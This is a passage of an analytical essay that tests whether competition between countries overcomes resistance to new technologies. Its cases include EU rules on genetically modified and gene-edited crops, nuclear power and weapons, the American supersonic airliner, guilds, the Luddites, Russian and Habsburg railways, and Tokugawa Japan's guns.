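Genetically modified crops are a hard case for Hanson's argument, because two rich and closely connected regions disagreed about them for decades. American farmers plant more than 70 million hectares of modified crops a year, while farmers in the European Union plant about 0.1 million. In 1999 the EU began a de facto moratorium on approving new modified crops, which lasted into the early 2000s. Cultivation stayed rare after it ended.

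Nye's explanation doesn't work here either. The United States adopted the crops early and set a permissive standard, which European regulators readily defied. A defender of Hanson could reply that EU members make these rules largely together, so Europe's refusal was closer to one decision than to more than two dozen. The defender could also suggest that there were two elites, one on each side of the Atlantic. The first reply has some force, but the second would make the theory impossible to refute, since any lasting disagreement could be taken as evidence of another elite.

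The evidence doesn't support the strong thesis about competition either. Europe did not grow most of these crops for over two decades while major rivals did, and it stayed rich. It could do so partly because its livestock farmers import millions of tonnes of soya a year for animal feed, much of it genetically modified, and so benefit from a technology that their neighbours can barely plant. The stakes were also modest, as Shulman points out.

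In June 2026 the European Parliament approved a regulation that relaxes EU rules for some plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), which include CRISPR. The regulation divides edited plants into two categories, according to Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. NGT-1 plants have only a limited number of changes, of a kind that could have come from conventional breeding, and the law will treat them like any other crop. NGT-2 plants have more extensive changes and still need a risk assessment and authorisation under the old rules.

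Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides can't qualify as NGT-1, because Parliament insisted on excluding them. Those are the main traits of the modified crops grown in America, so the EU still refuses most of what it originally refused. It also still has no equivalent route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, as Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti note in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU*.

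Supporters of the EU's law on new genomic techniques stressed competitiveness. Jessica Polfjärd, who steered it through Parliament, said that Europe had chosen "innovation, competitiveness, and food security". The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) includes making farmers more competitive and less dependent on imports among its main points. Companies outside the EU were already selling or developing edited plants such as low-gluten wheat and drought-tolerant maize. Thirty European farming and food organisations welcomed the law, according to ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026). Opponents said Parliament had failed farmers, consumers and plant breeders, according to EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026), published on the day of the vote.

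Competition may have helped overcome public resistance, but politicians tend to use whichever arguments sound best, and Polfjärd also promised less dependence on pesticides. Argentina and England, among others, had already relaxed their rules for edited plants, so Hanson's theory would predict the change as well. The product was also different, and someone who objects to putting a bacterial gene into maize may not mind a small edit that conventional breeding could have produced.

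Any competitive pressure also worked slowly. Negotiations took more than eight years, and the new rules will apply in 2028 at the earliest, two years after they enter into force.

### When copying should outweigh competition

Governments are likely to copy one another's refusals most readily when the gains from a technology are spread thinly or arrive late. No rival is then visibly pulling ahead, and officials who permit the technology risk blame now for benefits that their successors will enjoy. Moral objections strengthen the effect by drawing in people from outside the field, who make it harder for a government to stand apart. All of this applies to heritable editing but less so to modified crops, since a farmer can see within a season or two whether a new seed pays. This may be why one large bloc adopted modified crops despite the other's objections.

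A visible military gain should have the opposite effect. A government that sees a rival with a much better weapon won't wait for foreign regulators to approve it, and it will be blamed at home if it does nothing. The small model of the regulator omits this because it assumes that forbidding a technology has no downside. Copying alone also doesn't easily explain the link Milner and Solstad found between faster adoption and a more even spread of power.

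Copying can also defeat public resistance. If elites everywhere decide that a modern country must have some technology, a reluctant government will come under pressure to adopt it, even if no rival has gained anything from it. Its ministers will probably talk about the danger of falling behind, so their speeches are poor evidence of their motives. The order in which governments adopt the technology would be better evidence. If competition is the cause, governments with the most threatening rivals should move first. If governments are copying, the first to move should be those whose officials and experts have the closest ties to countries that already have the technology.

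## How large the advantage must be: nuclear power, nuclear weapons and supersonic airliners

If a rival's gain can break a consensus among cautious governments, it matters how big the gain has to be. The fairest way to find out is to compare technologies that came from the same science and period and often faced the same public, such as nuclear reactors and nuclear bombs. Shulman explains their different histories by arguing that a country could do without cheap reactors but not without the bomb or an ally that had it. This is plausible, but some countries embraced reactors and some gave up bombs.

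### What countries lost by refusing reactors

In a case study for AI Impacts, Heninger estimates that some countries forgo billions or tens of billions of dollars a year by resisting nuclear power, and accept thousands or tens of thousands of extra deaths. Most of the deaths come from air pollution, because the usual alternative is burning fuel.

His American estimate assumes that, under different regulation, nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. The United States uses about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year. If a fifth of that switched from coal to nuclear, the direct saving would be

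0.2 × 4 billion × $20 = $16 billion a year

The switch would also prevent about 20,000 early deaths and $30 billion of climate damage a year. If nuclear power replaced natural gas instead, there would be almost no direct saving, and it would prevent only about 2,000 early deaths a year. American utilities have moved heavily from coal to gas since 2010, so the lower figures are now more relevant.

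The effect of Germany's refusal is easier to measure because it closed reactors that were already running. They supplied around a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). Chancellor Angela Merkel had earlier reversed a slow phase-out begun by a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens. After Fukushima and large protests in Germany, her government shut eight reactors immediately and set a deadline for the rest. The last three closed in April 2023.

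AI Impacts cites an analysis by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha of the effects of closing about half of Germany's nuclear plants. Operating costs rose by $1.6 billion a year, climate damage by $1.8 billion, and early deaths from air pollution by 1,100. The benefits, from less waste and a lower risk of accidents, were worth $0.2 billion.

These losses are serious, especially the deaths, but they are a tiny threat to Germany's position among its rivals. The net financial and climate cost is about $3.2 billion a year, less than 0.1% of an economy of roughly $4 trillion. Even the $16 billion in the American estimate is well under 0.1% of American output. Much of the climate benefit would also have gone to other countries.

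France and Italy both depended on imported oil when its price suddenly rose in 1973. The French prime minister, Pierre Messmer, responded with a huge programme of nuclear reactors, which his government announced without a public or parliamentary debate. There were large protests, but France kept building and now makes about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power. Italy held referendums in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. The anti-nuclear side won 70–80% of the vote on each of three questions, and by 1990 Italy had shut all four of its plants. A later government called this a mistake that had cost more than €50 billion and planned new reactors, but 94% of voters rejected the plan in 2011.

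France and Italy faced much the same economic incentive but made opposite choices about nuclear power and kept to them for decades. The size of the advantage can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that Italian opponents, unlike French ones, had a way to turn their objection into law. Italy also lost less by refusing because it could import electricity from its neighbours' nuclear plants, much as European livestock farmers import genetically modified soya.

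Japan retreated more abruptly. It shut down all its reactors after Fukushima, and only 15 of the original 54 had restarted by June 2026 (Yamaguchi, 2026, *Reactor reboot at world's largest nuclear plant highlights flaws*).

### Were reactors simply too expensive?

Perhaps high costs would have led to the same decisions without public resistance. Pielke reports in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that American nuclear plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but that by the late 1970s the same types routinely took 150 to 200. Construction costs rose from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt of capacity to nearly $11,000. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* recounts that the US Atomic Energy Commission projected in 1973 that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but they supplied about 20%.

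But resistance can itself raise costs, so the two explanations can overlap. Opponents of nuclear power blocked some plants, starting with one at Bodega Bay in California in the 1960s, but never won a national ban. Instead, regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Heninger isn't sure whether activists intended this or whether regulators had no reason to care if anyone built reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* dates the worst of the increase to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, after which delays multiplied for about a third of the American fleet. The accident can't be the full explanation either, because utilities had begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity started growing more slowly than they had expected.

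Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016). They found that costs rose much less in many places than in the United States, and fell in some. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to get more expensive. Two of them worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which favours nuclear power.

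*A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* (Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, 2016) objected that the study ignored problems with the French data and used "overnight" costs, which leave out interest. If a company spends evenly through construction and borrows at 7%, interest adds about a fifth to the cost of a plant that takes five years to build, and about two thirds to the cost of one that takes fourteen. Overnight costs therefore understate the cost of the slowest projects the most. Including interest makes nuclear power look more expensive, but it also makes the delays that regulators caused look more damaging.

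The cost explanation fits Germany worst. Cost explains fairly well why the United States built so few reactors after 1980, but Germany closed reactors it had already built, and most of a reactor's cost is in building it. AI Impacts quotes an estimate of $29 per megawatt-hour for running an existing American plant, compared with $44–73 for electricity from gas. A government worried only about money would therefore have run its reactors until they wore out.

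### Why governments are changing their minds

Opposition to nuclear power has weakened in several countries since 2022. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, and Estonia, which has no reactors, passed its first nuclear law in June 2026, according to *The Nuclear Renaissance* (Couture and van de Wiel, 2026). In September 2026 the Italian Senate voted 81 to 51 for a law that prepares the way for small modular reactors, which manufacturers would make largely in factories. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) cites a June poll in which about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plant.

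The Italian government's reasons were rising demand for electricity, climate targets, and the dangers of depending on imported energy, which Russia's invasion of Ukraine had exposed. Japan restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the world's largest nuclear plant, when a global oil crisis made imported fuel look especially risky.

The pressure on Italy came from abroad, but it wasn't competitive pressure in the usual sense, because Italy feared losing its gas supply rather than what France might do with its reactors. Gas had become a less reliable substitute for nuclear power, which made the same reactors worth more than in 2011. Some of the resistance also faded by itself, since support in Italy is strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl.

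Competition plays a clearer part in the United States, where AI companies want a great deal of electricity quickly. The government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, and two of them have contracts with technology companies that will pay a premium for the power, according to Associated Press' *U.S. is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026). But all three had closed largely because their electricity was too expensive, so their revival shows that rich customers can rescue an unprofitable plant but gives little evidence about whether they can overcome public opposition.

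Most of the electricity in these deals will also come from existing reactors. In October 2026 Amazon agreed to buy 690 megawatts from a plant in Maryland, of which only 190 will be new capacity. Google signed an agreement that will add 890 megawatts, again without building a new reactor, according to nuclear-news' *AI’s real bottleneck is electricity. Who will pay for it?* (2026). The companies have also signed agreements with developers of small reactors, but don't expect power from them until the 2030s.

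Ireland is the clearest example of AI's demand for electricity leading a country to reconsider its rejection of nuclear power. Protests that began in 1978 stopped plans for a nuclear plant there, and the country has banned the technology since 1999. Data centres now use nearly a quarter of Ireland's electricity, and their consumption grew by 10% in 2025. So far the government has responded only by restarting the debate on nuclear power, according to nuclear-news' *Data centres drive Ireland to reopen nuclear power debate* (2026).

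In other countries, too, laws have moved faster than construction. Italy's law authorises no reactors, and industry estimates put a single 300-megawatt small reactor at €3–6 billion, or €10,000–20,000 per kilowatt. Japan now lets utilities replace old reactors with new ones, but the utilities are holding back (Ziegler, *Japans Pläne für neue Atomreaktoren stoßen bei Stromkonzernen auf Zurückhaltung*, 2026). In Germany, a group of former plant managers asked the government in June 2026 to bring reactors back, but conceded that under current rules the plants' operators had no interest in doing so. Experts in Germany's economics ministry reportedly doubt that small reactors are ready for the market (ntv, *Reiches Fachleute zweifeln offenbar an Mini-AKW*, 2026). If nobody builds reactors after a ban ends, the ban was doing the country less harm than its critics thought, at least by then.

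### Who built the bomb, and who stopped

Ten states have built nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which later dismantled its own. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* notes that far more states could have built them.

The order in which countries acquired nuclear weapons mostly follows their fears, as the argument from competition predicts. American scientists began because they thought Germany might build a bomb first. The Soviet Union hurried to match the United States. India lost a border war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Pakistan then feared India. France had an ally with nuclear weapons, but its leaders doubted that the Americans would risk their own cities to defend Paris.

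It's less clear that competition overcame public resistance in these countries, because the public mostly had no chance to resist. The American programme was secret until Hiroshima. In January 1947 a handful of British ministers decided to build a bomb, and Parliament learned of it more than a year later. Such secrecy is itself an effect of rivalry, but it makes the great powers' bombs weaker evidence for the strong thesis than they appear. They show that governments wanted the weapon very much, but not what would have happened if voters had organised against it in time.

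Many states that could have built a bomb relied on an ally's instead. West Germany, Italy and Japan all had the industry to build one and faced a serious enemy, but they accepted American protection. South Korea and Taiwan began secret programmes and stopped under American pressure. These countries could do without their own bomb because an ally had one.

Sweden is more interesting because it was neutral and had no formal ally. It started nuclear weapons research in 1945, and in 1954 the head of its armed forces publicly recommended acquiring them. The Soviet Union was just across the Baltic. A poll in 1957 found Swedes almost evenly divided. The governing Social Democrats were also split, and the party's women's organisation campaigned hard against a bomb. The government put off the decision but allowed research on protection against nuclear attack, which preserved much of the expertise.

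Over the next decade, the case for a Swedish bomb weakened. The armed forces worked out that a nuclear programme would take money from aircraft and other conventional weapons they wanted more. Military planners also expected that the United States would probably not let the Soviet Union conquer Sweden, whatever its treaty obligations. A small arsenal might even have made the country a target. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and gave up the option.

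How much credit the opponents deserve is debatable, since by the end the generals no longer disagreed with them. But without the opponents, Sweden might well have committed itself to building the bomb in the late 1950s, when enthusiasm for it was highest. The delay gave the government time to find out that it could manage without nuclear weapons.

### A bomb Europeans kept out and missiles they didn't

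Western Europe in the late 1970s and early 1980s is a closer comparison, because many of the same people protested against two American weapons within a few years of each other.

The neutron bomb was a small nuclear weapon that released more of its energy as radiation and less as blast. NATO planners wanted it to kill the crews of Soviet tanks while doing less damage to the German towns around them. When the *Washington Post* revealed the plans in 1977, critics called it a weapon that killed people and spared property, and feared it would make a nuclear war easier to start. More than a million people in the Netherlands signed a petition against it. European governments were reluctant to be seen asking for it. The West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, would accept it only if another country on the continent did too, and President Jimmy Carter didn't want to take sole responsibility for a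 weapon he disliked. In April 1978 Carter deferred production.

His successor, Ronald Reagan, ordered production in 1981, but the warheads stayed in the United States. Opponents had failed to prevent the weapon's development but succeeded in preventing its deployment in Europe, where it mattered.

They had less success against missiles. The Soviet Union had begun to deploy the SS-20, a new mobile missile that could reach all of Western Europe. In December 1979 NATO decided to install 572 American missiles in five European countries from 1983 unless negotiations made them unnecessary. In October 1983 around a million people demonstrated against the missiles in West Germany and about half a million in The Hague. Polls often found majorities opposed, although the results depended on the wording of the question. The West German parliament approved the missiles anyway that November, and the first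 ones arrived within days.

Elections help to explain why the protesters lost. Helmut Kohl in West Germany and Margaret Thatcher in Britain supported the missiles, and both won comfortably in 1983, when many voters cared more about the economy. Opposition was widespread, and intense among a large minority, but voters didn't replace enough legislators to stop the deployment.

Rivalry also mattered. The Soviet Union had fielded no neutron bombs for NATO to match, and NATO already had thousands of other short-range nuclear weapons in Europe. To justify the missiles, governments could point to the SS-20s aimed at them and to a formal promise among allies. Backing out would have suggested that Moscow could veto NATO's decisions by frightening Western voters.

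In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, including all those that NATO had installed. Supporters of the deployment say that it forced the Soviet Union to bargain. Members of the peace movement reply that they had pushed Western leaders into offering to give up the whole category, which Reagan first did in 1981 with anxious Europeans in mind. Nobody can know what would have happened without the deployment or without the protests, but NATO's missiles were removed only when the Soviet Union gave up its own.

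### Congress and the supersonic airliner

The main argument for an American supersonic airliner was also that the United States would otherwise fall behind foreign rivals. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, and the Soviet Union was working on the Tupolev Tu-144. President John F. Kennedy announced an American competitor in 1963, and Boeing won the contract.

A supersonic aircraft creates a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a boom. In 1964 the US government tested the public's tolerance by making more than 1,200 booms over Oklahoma City in six months. About a quarter of residents said they couldn't learn to live with them. Campaigners turned the boom into a national issue and later raised worries about the ozone layer, while many economists doubted that the planned American airliner would ever pay for itself. In March 1971 the Senate voted 51 to 46 to end its funding,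 although the Soviet Tu-144 and the Anglo-French Concorde had already flown. Two years later the government banned civil supersonic flights over land.

The United States lost almost nothing by refusing to build a supersonic airliner. Boeing laid off thousands of workers, but its slower and much larger 747 dominated long-distance travel. Britain and France spent more than £1 billion developing Concorde and sold it only to their own national airlines, which flew 14 of them until 2003. The Soviet Tu-144 carried passengers for about seven months.

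The American airliner probably fails the three-part test for a true refusal, because nobody could have made money from it. The case still shows how legislators responded to the fear of falling behind. In 1971 Congress couldn't know how badly Concorde would sell, and President Richard Nixon warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation, but a narrow majority still voted against the airliner.

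The ban on supersonic flights over land also shrank the market for Concorde, a foreign aircraft, which could never fly at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. When a country with a large market refuses a technology, it can sometimes reduce what its rivals gain from adopting it. It is hard to say how much the ban hurt Concorde, because fuel prices rose sharply the same year.

In June 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to repeal the ban within 180 days and write noise limits to replace it. He blamed the ban for weakening American competitiveness, but the technology had also changed. That January an experimental jet from the American start-up Boom had broken the sound barrier without an audible boom on the ground. It flew high and only slightly faster than sound, so the warmer air below bent the shock wave back upwards. NASA's X-59, a research aircraft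 whose shape should soften the boom to a thump, first flew in October 2025.

Opponents originally objected mostly to the noise, so a quiet aircraft would satisfy them more than defeat them. It would still have to make money. By the end of 2026, no airline was flying passengers at supersonic speed, and Boom had announced that it would first sell a version of its engine as a gas turbine to power AI data centres.

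### What separates the cases

The table rates each case roughly as the governments involved saw it at the time. It omits American reactors, whose outcome is unclear because the effects of cost and public resistance are too hard to separate.

| Case | Size of gain | Who captures it | Military relevance | Substitutes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors in France | Modest | Mostly the adopter | Low | Coal, imported oil | Adopted |
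| Reactors in Germany and Italy | Modest | Mostly the adopter; climate benefit shared | Low | Coal, gas, imported electricity | Refused for decades; Italy now reversing |
| The great powers' first bombs | Very large | The adopter | Very high | None, or an ally they didn't fully trust | Adopted |
| Sweden's bomb | Uncertain | The adopter | Very high | Conventional forces, probable American help | Refused |
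| NATO's missiles, 1983 | Large, mainly political | The alliance | High | Few | Adopted, then removed by treaty |
| Neutron bomb | Modest | The alliance | High | Thousands of other warheads | Kept out of Europe |
| American supersonic airliner | Small | Manufacturer and airlines | Low | Ordinary jets | Refused |

Military relevance explains these cases less well than Shulman's contrast would suggest, since Sweden and NATO both passed up weapons. The availability of substitutes explains them best, with French reactors as the only exception. This makes sense because the pressure on a government to adopt a technology depends on how much better the technology is than the best alternative. Electricity is enormously valuable, but reactors are worth only the advantage of nuclear electricity over electricity from other sources. When Russian gas became unreliable, that advantage grew and some refusals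 of nuclear power weakened.

Seven cases are too few to establish this. If coin tosses decided which cases had each of the four features, at least one feature would match six or more of the seven outcomes, in one direction or the other, about 41% of the time. The ratings are also open to argument. Critics said in 1983 that missiles on submarines could reach the same targets. If they were right, the presence or absence of substitutes matches only five outcomes, and coin tosses would produce a match at least that good for one of the four features about 91% of the time. Anyone rating these cases also already knows how they ended, which could bias the ratings.

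The cases also don't show whether a country would refuse a civilian technology worth 5% or 10% of its national income, because none of these countries faced that choice. Publics held out against reactors at a cost of around 0.1% of national income a year, and governments that felt their survival was at stake built nuclear weapons.

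## When foreign rivals break resistance at home: guilds, machine-breakers and railways

The contrast between French and Italian reactors suggests that the size of a technology's advantage is, on its own, a poor guide to whether a country will adopt it. It also matters whether opponents can constrain the decision-makers, and whether they can still do so once rivals have moved ahead. Economic historians have studied this mostly in Europe and Asia before 1914, when the opponents were often guilds, artisans or landowners and the decision-makers were usually monarchs or small elites.

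### Why creative societies stop

The economic historian Joel Mokyr won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on the causes of sustained growth, including how open a society is to change (Nobel Prize Outreach, *Joel Mokyr*, 2025). His essay *Creative Forces* (Reason, 1993) sets out what he calls Cardwell's Law, after the British historian Donald Cardwell. The law holds that a society left to itself is technologically creative only for short periods.

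Almost every new technique makes somebody worse off. Workers' skills lose value, and some people object on principle. Opponents would lose in the market, so they turn to courts, licences and guild rules. If they establish a general rule that new methods need approval, they no longer have to fight each invention separately.

Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated the struggle between new technology and resistance to it with urn models, in which each random draw changes the odds of the next. Under fairly general conditions, a single economy ended up permanently stagnant. Several competing economies could avoid this, even if each would have stagnated alone.

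An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a society has a 20% chance of stagnating in any century and never recovers by itself. The chance that it is still creative after ten centuries is about 11% (0.8¹⁰). Now suppose there are ten such societies, and a stagnant one always recovers by the next century if at least one rival is still creative. Progress ends only if all ten stagnate in the same century, which has about a one in ten million chance of happening in any given century (0.2¹⁰). But this assumes that the ten stagnate independently. If their elites copy one another, as Hanson believes, progress may be little safer with ten societies than with one.

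Mokyr argues that rivals keep a society open because they may adopt ideas its conservatives have rejected, and because badly treated inventors can emigrate. He says that rulers from Peter the Great to Atatürk gave creative people more freedom because they saw that their own political survival required it.

Mokyr's examples of countries that lost their technological lead fit this pattern less well. Seventeenth-century Holland and early nineteenth-century Britain had plenty of rivals, yet both eventually became followers. Competition kept innovation going somewhere in Europe, but individual countries could still fall behind, and a follower may adopt a new technology decades after the leader.

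### Guilds and the next town

Guilds, the associations of craftsmen that regulated many trades in European towns, show how opponents of a new technology can keep control over whether it is adopted. Mokyr (1997), in *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, describes three kinds of guild rule. Fixed prices stopped an inventor from underselling other members. Detailed procedures specified how to make each product. Limits on entry and long apprenticeships kept out people who might have brought ideas from other trades.

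Rulers sometimes overrode these rules. In the 1560s three Parisian coppersmiths invented a better military helmet, but the armourers had the exclusive right to make defensive weapons, and the coppersmiths could go ahead only after King Charles IX intervened. In 1855 Vienna's cabinetmakers sued Michael Thonet, who had invented a way of bending wood into furniture, because he wasn't registered in their trade. The court made his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory", and the suit failed.

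The historian S. R. Epstein disputed the view that guilds were mainly an obstacle, arguing that they passed technical knowledge from one generation to the next. Mokyr accepts that they did this but thinks that many of them became conservative over time.

Klaus Desmet, Avner Greif and Stephen Parente (2020) argue in *Spatial Competition, Innovation and Institutions* that competition between towns with different guilds weakened guild resistance. Industrialisation, in their account, depended on how strong this competition was, and a large market was not enough. Skilled craftsmen resist a machine if they expect it to reduce their earnings. In an isolated town, cheaper cloth attracts few new customers, so the machine mostly reduces the craftsmen's work. If a neighbouring town sells similar cloth, a lower price also wins customers from that town, so the craftsmen may gain from the machine.

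For example, suppose a machine halves the labour needed to make a piece of cloth and halves its price. If sales rise by 40%, the weavers have 30% less work. If sales triple because customers switch from the next town's weavers, they have 50% more. But once the next town buys the machine too, those customers go back, and the weavers in both towns may end up with less work than if neither had adopted it.

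When Desmet, Greif and Parente calibrated their model with historical data, it correctly predicted when England and China industrialised, nearly two centuries apart. This is only modest support for the model, because England and China differed in many other ways and the model had to match just two dates.

Competition between towns can also take work away from a town without ending resistance there. In the 1920s and 1930s, trade unions in Bombay fought changes to how cotton mills worked, and the city lost much of its market share to other areas. Mokyr cites research by Susan Wolcott which found that Indian workers blocked larger spindles in Bombay and two other cities.

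### When a ruler would rather stay poor

Monarchs could usually overrule guilds, yet some kept out technologies that would have given them more to tax. Acemoglu and Robinson (2006), in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective*, argue that rulers and elites are much more likely to block a technology when they fear losing power than when they fear losing only money, because those who keep power can take a share of the gains. British landowners, for instance, accepted industrialisation although it reduced the value of land, because they still dominated politics.

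Their model comes down to an inequality. Let s₀ be the ruler's chance of keeping power after blocking the technology, and s₁ the chance after adopting it. Adoption multiplies revenue by α, and revenue is worth nothing to a ruler who has been overthrown. The ruler blocks the technology when

s₀ > αs₁, or equivalently s₀ − s₁ > (α − 1)s₁

The left side of the second version is the expected loss of power, and the right side is the expected gain in revenue as a fraction of present revenue.

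A foreign threat adds the chance of avoiding conquest, which is d₀ for a ruler who blocks and d₁ for one who adopts. The ruler now blocks when

s₀d₀ − s₁d₁ > (α − 1)s₁d₁

Suppose adoption would raise revenue by 25% but reduce the ruler's chance of surviving domestic challenges from 90% to 60%. Acemoglu and Robinson assume that a seriously threatened country's chance of avoiding conquest rises in proportion to its output, so a 60% chance without the technology becomes 75% with it.

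| | Loss of power from adopting | Gain in revenue from adopting | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No foreign threat | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | 0.25 × 0.60 = 0.15 | Block |
| Serious foreign threat | 0.54 − 0.45 = 0.09 | 0.25 × 0.45 ≈ 0.11 | Adopt |

The threat reduces both sides but reduces the loss of power far more, because a ruler who blocks the technology may now lose power anyway.

With these numbers and no foreign threat, a ruler adopts the technology only if the chance of surviving the domestic consequences is at least 72% (0.9 ÷ 1.25). A serious threat lowers this to about 58% (0.9 ÷ 1.25²). A ruler who expects a chance below that will keep blocking the technology, however dangerous the neighbours are. The exception is a technology that improves security by more than it raises output, such as a better gun or a railway that carries troops.

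Acemoglu and Robinson also find that the most secure and the least secure rulers tend to adopt new technology. The most secure have nothing to fear from change, and the least secure will be thrown out if they don't deliver growth. Rulers in between may block it, and are more likely to if power brings them a large income from something other than the new industry, such as land worked by serfs.

The model leaves out public resistance. Its citizens all gain from the technology and are more likely to replace a ruler who withholds it. To represent a public that opposes the technology, we would have to assume that adoption lowers s₁ because people might revolt.

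### The machine-breakers

British textile workers revolted and lost. In the early 1800s, some had first asked Parliament to enforce a 1551 statute prohibiting gig mills, which raised the nap on woollen cloth. Parliament repealed the statute in 1809.

Between 1811 and 1816 the Luddites, named after the mythical leader Ned Ludd, attacked machines in the Midlands and the north of England. Not all of them objected to new technology. Many stocking-makers in Nottinghamshire had used frames for generations and were angry about low wages and shoddy work. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed cloth with heavy hand shears, were trying to keep out machines that could replace them.

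The government sent 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to the Peninsular War in 1808, according to the economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey, as quoted by the Japanese research institute RIETI. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital offence to break stocking frames. Seventeen men were hanged at York in January 1813 for murder, robbery and an attack on a mill. By a contemporary count, the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817.

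Frey's explanation, as summarised in Tech Human's *The Technology Trap*, is that the workers had no political power and the government considered mechanised factories vital to Britain's position in trade. Some officials did share this concern about trade. In 1779, after crowds destroyed cotton machines in Lancashire, the county's magistrates resolved that wrecking machines in Britain would only drive them abroad and harm British trade.

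But a government of property owners, at war with Napoleon and afraid of revolution, would probably have put down riots even if it had not worried about foreign trade. The Swing riots of 1830 took place in farming, which the Corn Laws protected from foreign grain. Farm workers across southern England destroyed threshing machines, which took away their winter work. Riots were twice as likely where farmers used the new threshers, according to research described in an LSE blog post. The state hanged 19 people and transported about 500 to Australia, so it was willing to punish machine-breakers harshly even when no foreign competitor was involved.

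But mechanical shears spread in an industry that sold abroad, while threshers became less common in one with a protected home market. Some Norfolk magistrates advised farmers to give up their threshers, and the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded in *Captain Swing* (1969) that the machines didn't return on the old scale. This contrast fits Frey's explanation, although threshers also saved farmers little money when wages were low.

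Researchers have offered at least two explanations for why Britain's landed elite sided with the manufacturers. *Distributional Coalitions, the Industrial Revolution, and the Origins of Economic Growth* (Mokyr and Nye, 2007) argues that elites seeking privileges for themselves supported institutional changes that eventually helped industry, even at the expense of their own class. Acemoglu and Robinson emphasise that these elites felt safe. The House of Lords protected them, and they gave up power slowly enough to remain influential for about a century. In France, by contrast, machine-breaking in 1789 was part of a revolution, and employers had more reason to fear what might follow if they introduced a new machine.

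### Railways in Russia and Austria

In 1860, Russia and the Habsburg Empire were much less industrialised than Britain. Acemoglu and Robinson cite an index of industrial output per person, with Britain in 1900 set at 100, on which Britain scored 64, Austria-Hungary 11 and Russia 8. They blame the gap largely on rulers who thought that railways and factories would spread revolution. The Habsburg emperor Francis I reportedly rejected a plan for a steam railway for this reason.

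Under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, Russia opened a short railway from St Petersburg to Tsarskoye Selo in 1837 and a much longer one from St Petersburg to Moscow in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson mistakenly report that only one line was built during his reign. Nicholas approved the Moscow line over the objections of several ministers. His policy was closer to caution than refusal, but Russia still had only about 1,000 km of track when he died, compared with more than 13,000 km in Britain.

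The Crimean War, which Russia lost in 1856 to an alliance led by Britain and France, showed how this caution had weakened the country. No railway ran to the Crimea, so the army had to move supplies by cart over bad roads. Nicholas's successor, Alexander II, freed the serfs in 1861 and encouraged large-scale railway building. By 1880 Russia had more than 20,000 km of track.

This is probably the best case for the claim that a foreign threat can break resistance at home, although Russia's resistance came from the top. Nicholas died during the war, and the defeat and the change of tsar came within about a year of each other, so their effects are hard to separate. Alexander might have built railways anyway, though perhaps not so many or so soon.

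The old elite's fears were also reasonable, since industrialisation created an urban working class and there was a revolution in 1905. By the inequality, Nicholas may have judged his chances correctly and faced too weak a threat for most of his reign.

The Habsburg case is weaker evidence about the effect of foreign rivals, because the pressure was domestic. The first steam railway could go ahead only after Francis died in 1835, and the state began its own railway-building programme in 1841. According to Acemoglu and Robinson, the decisive change came with the revolution of 1848, after which the government freed the peasants and promoted industry much more vigorously. The emperors had kept industry out in the hope of preventing a revolution, and once one happened anyway, this policy no longer seemed to protect them.

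In Prussia, too, the state was at first suspicious of railways and mainly interested in industries with military uses. Prussian landowners became friendlier to industry in the second half of the nineteenth century, once they had allied with manufacturers in a way that secured their power and later protected their grain from imports. Elites can thus stop resisting because they have found a way to keep their power. Foreign competition may encourage such bargains but doesn't guarantee them.

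### Did Japan give up the gun?

Portuguese traders brought firearms to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them in large numbers. Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made famous the claim that the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, restricted gunmaking to a few licensed places and ordered fewer and fewer guns, and that the samurai returned to the sword. Perrin offered this as proof that a society can give up an advanced weapon. Mokyr goes further, stating that the Tokugawa government eliminated the production and use of muskets.

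Historians of Japan have raised serious objections. The shogunate and regional lords kept stocks of guns, and gunnery schools kept teaching. David Howell has shown that villagers widely used guns to kill or scare away the boar and deer that ate their crops. The government regulated these guns but didn't get rid of them. Demand for military guns fell mostly because the wars had ended, which left gunmakers little reason to improve their designs.

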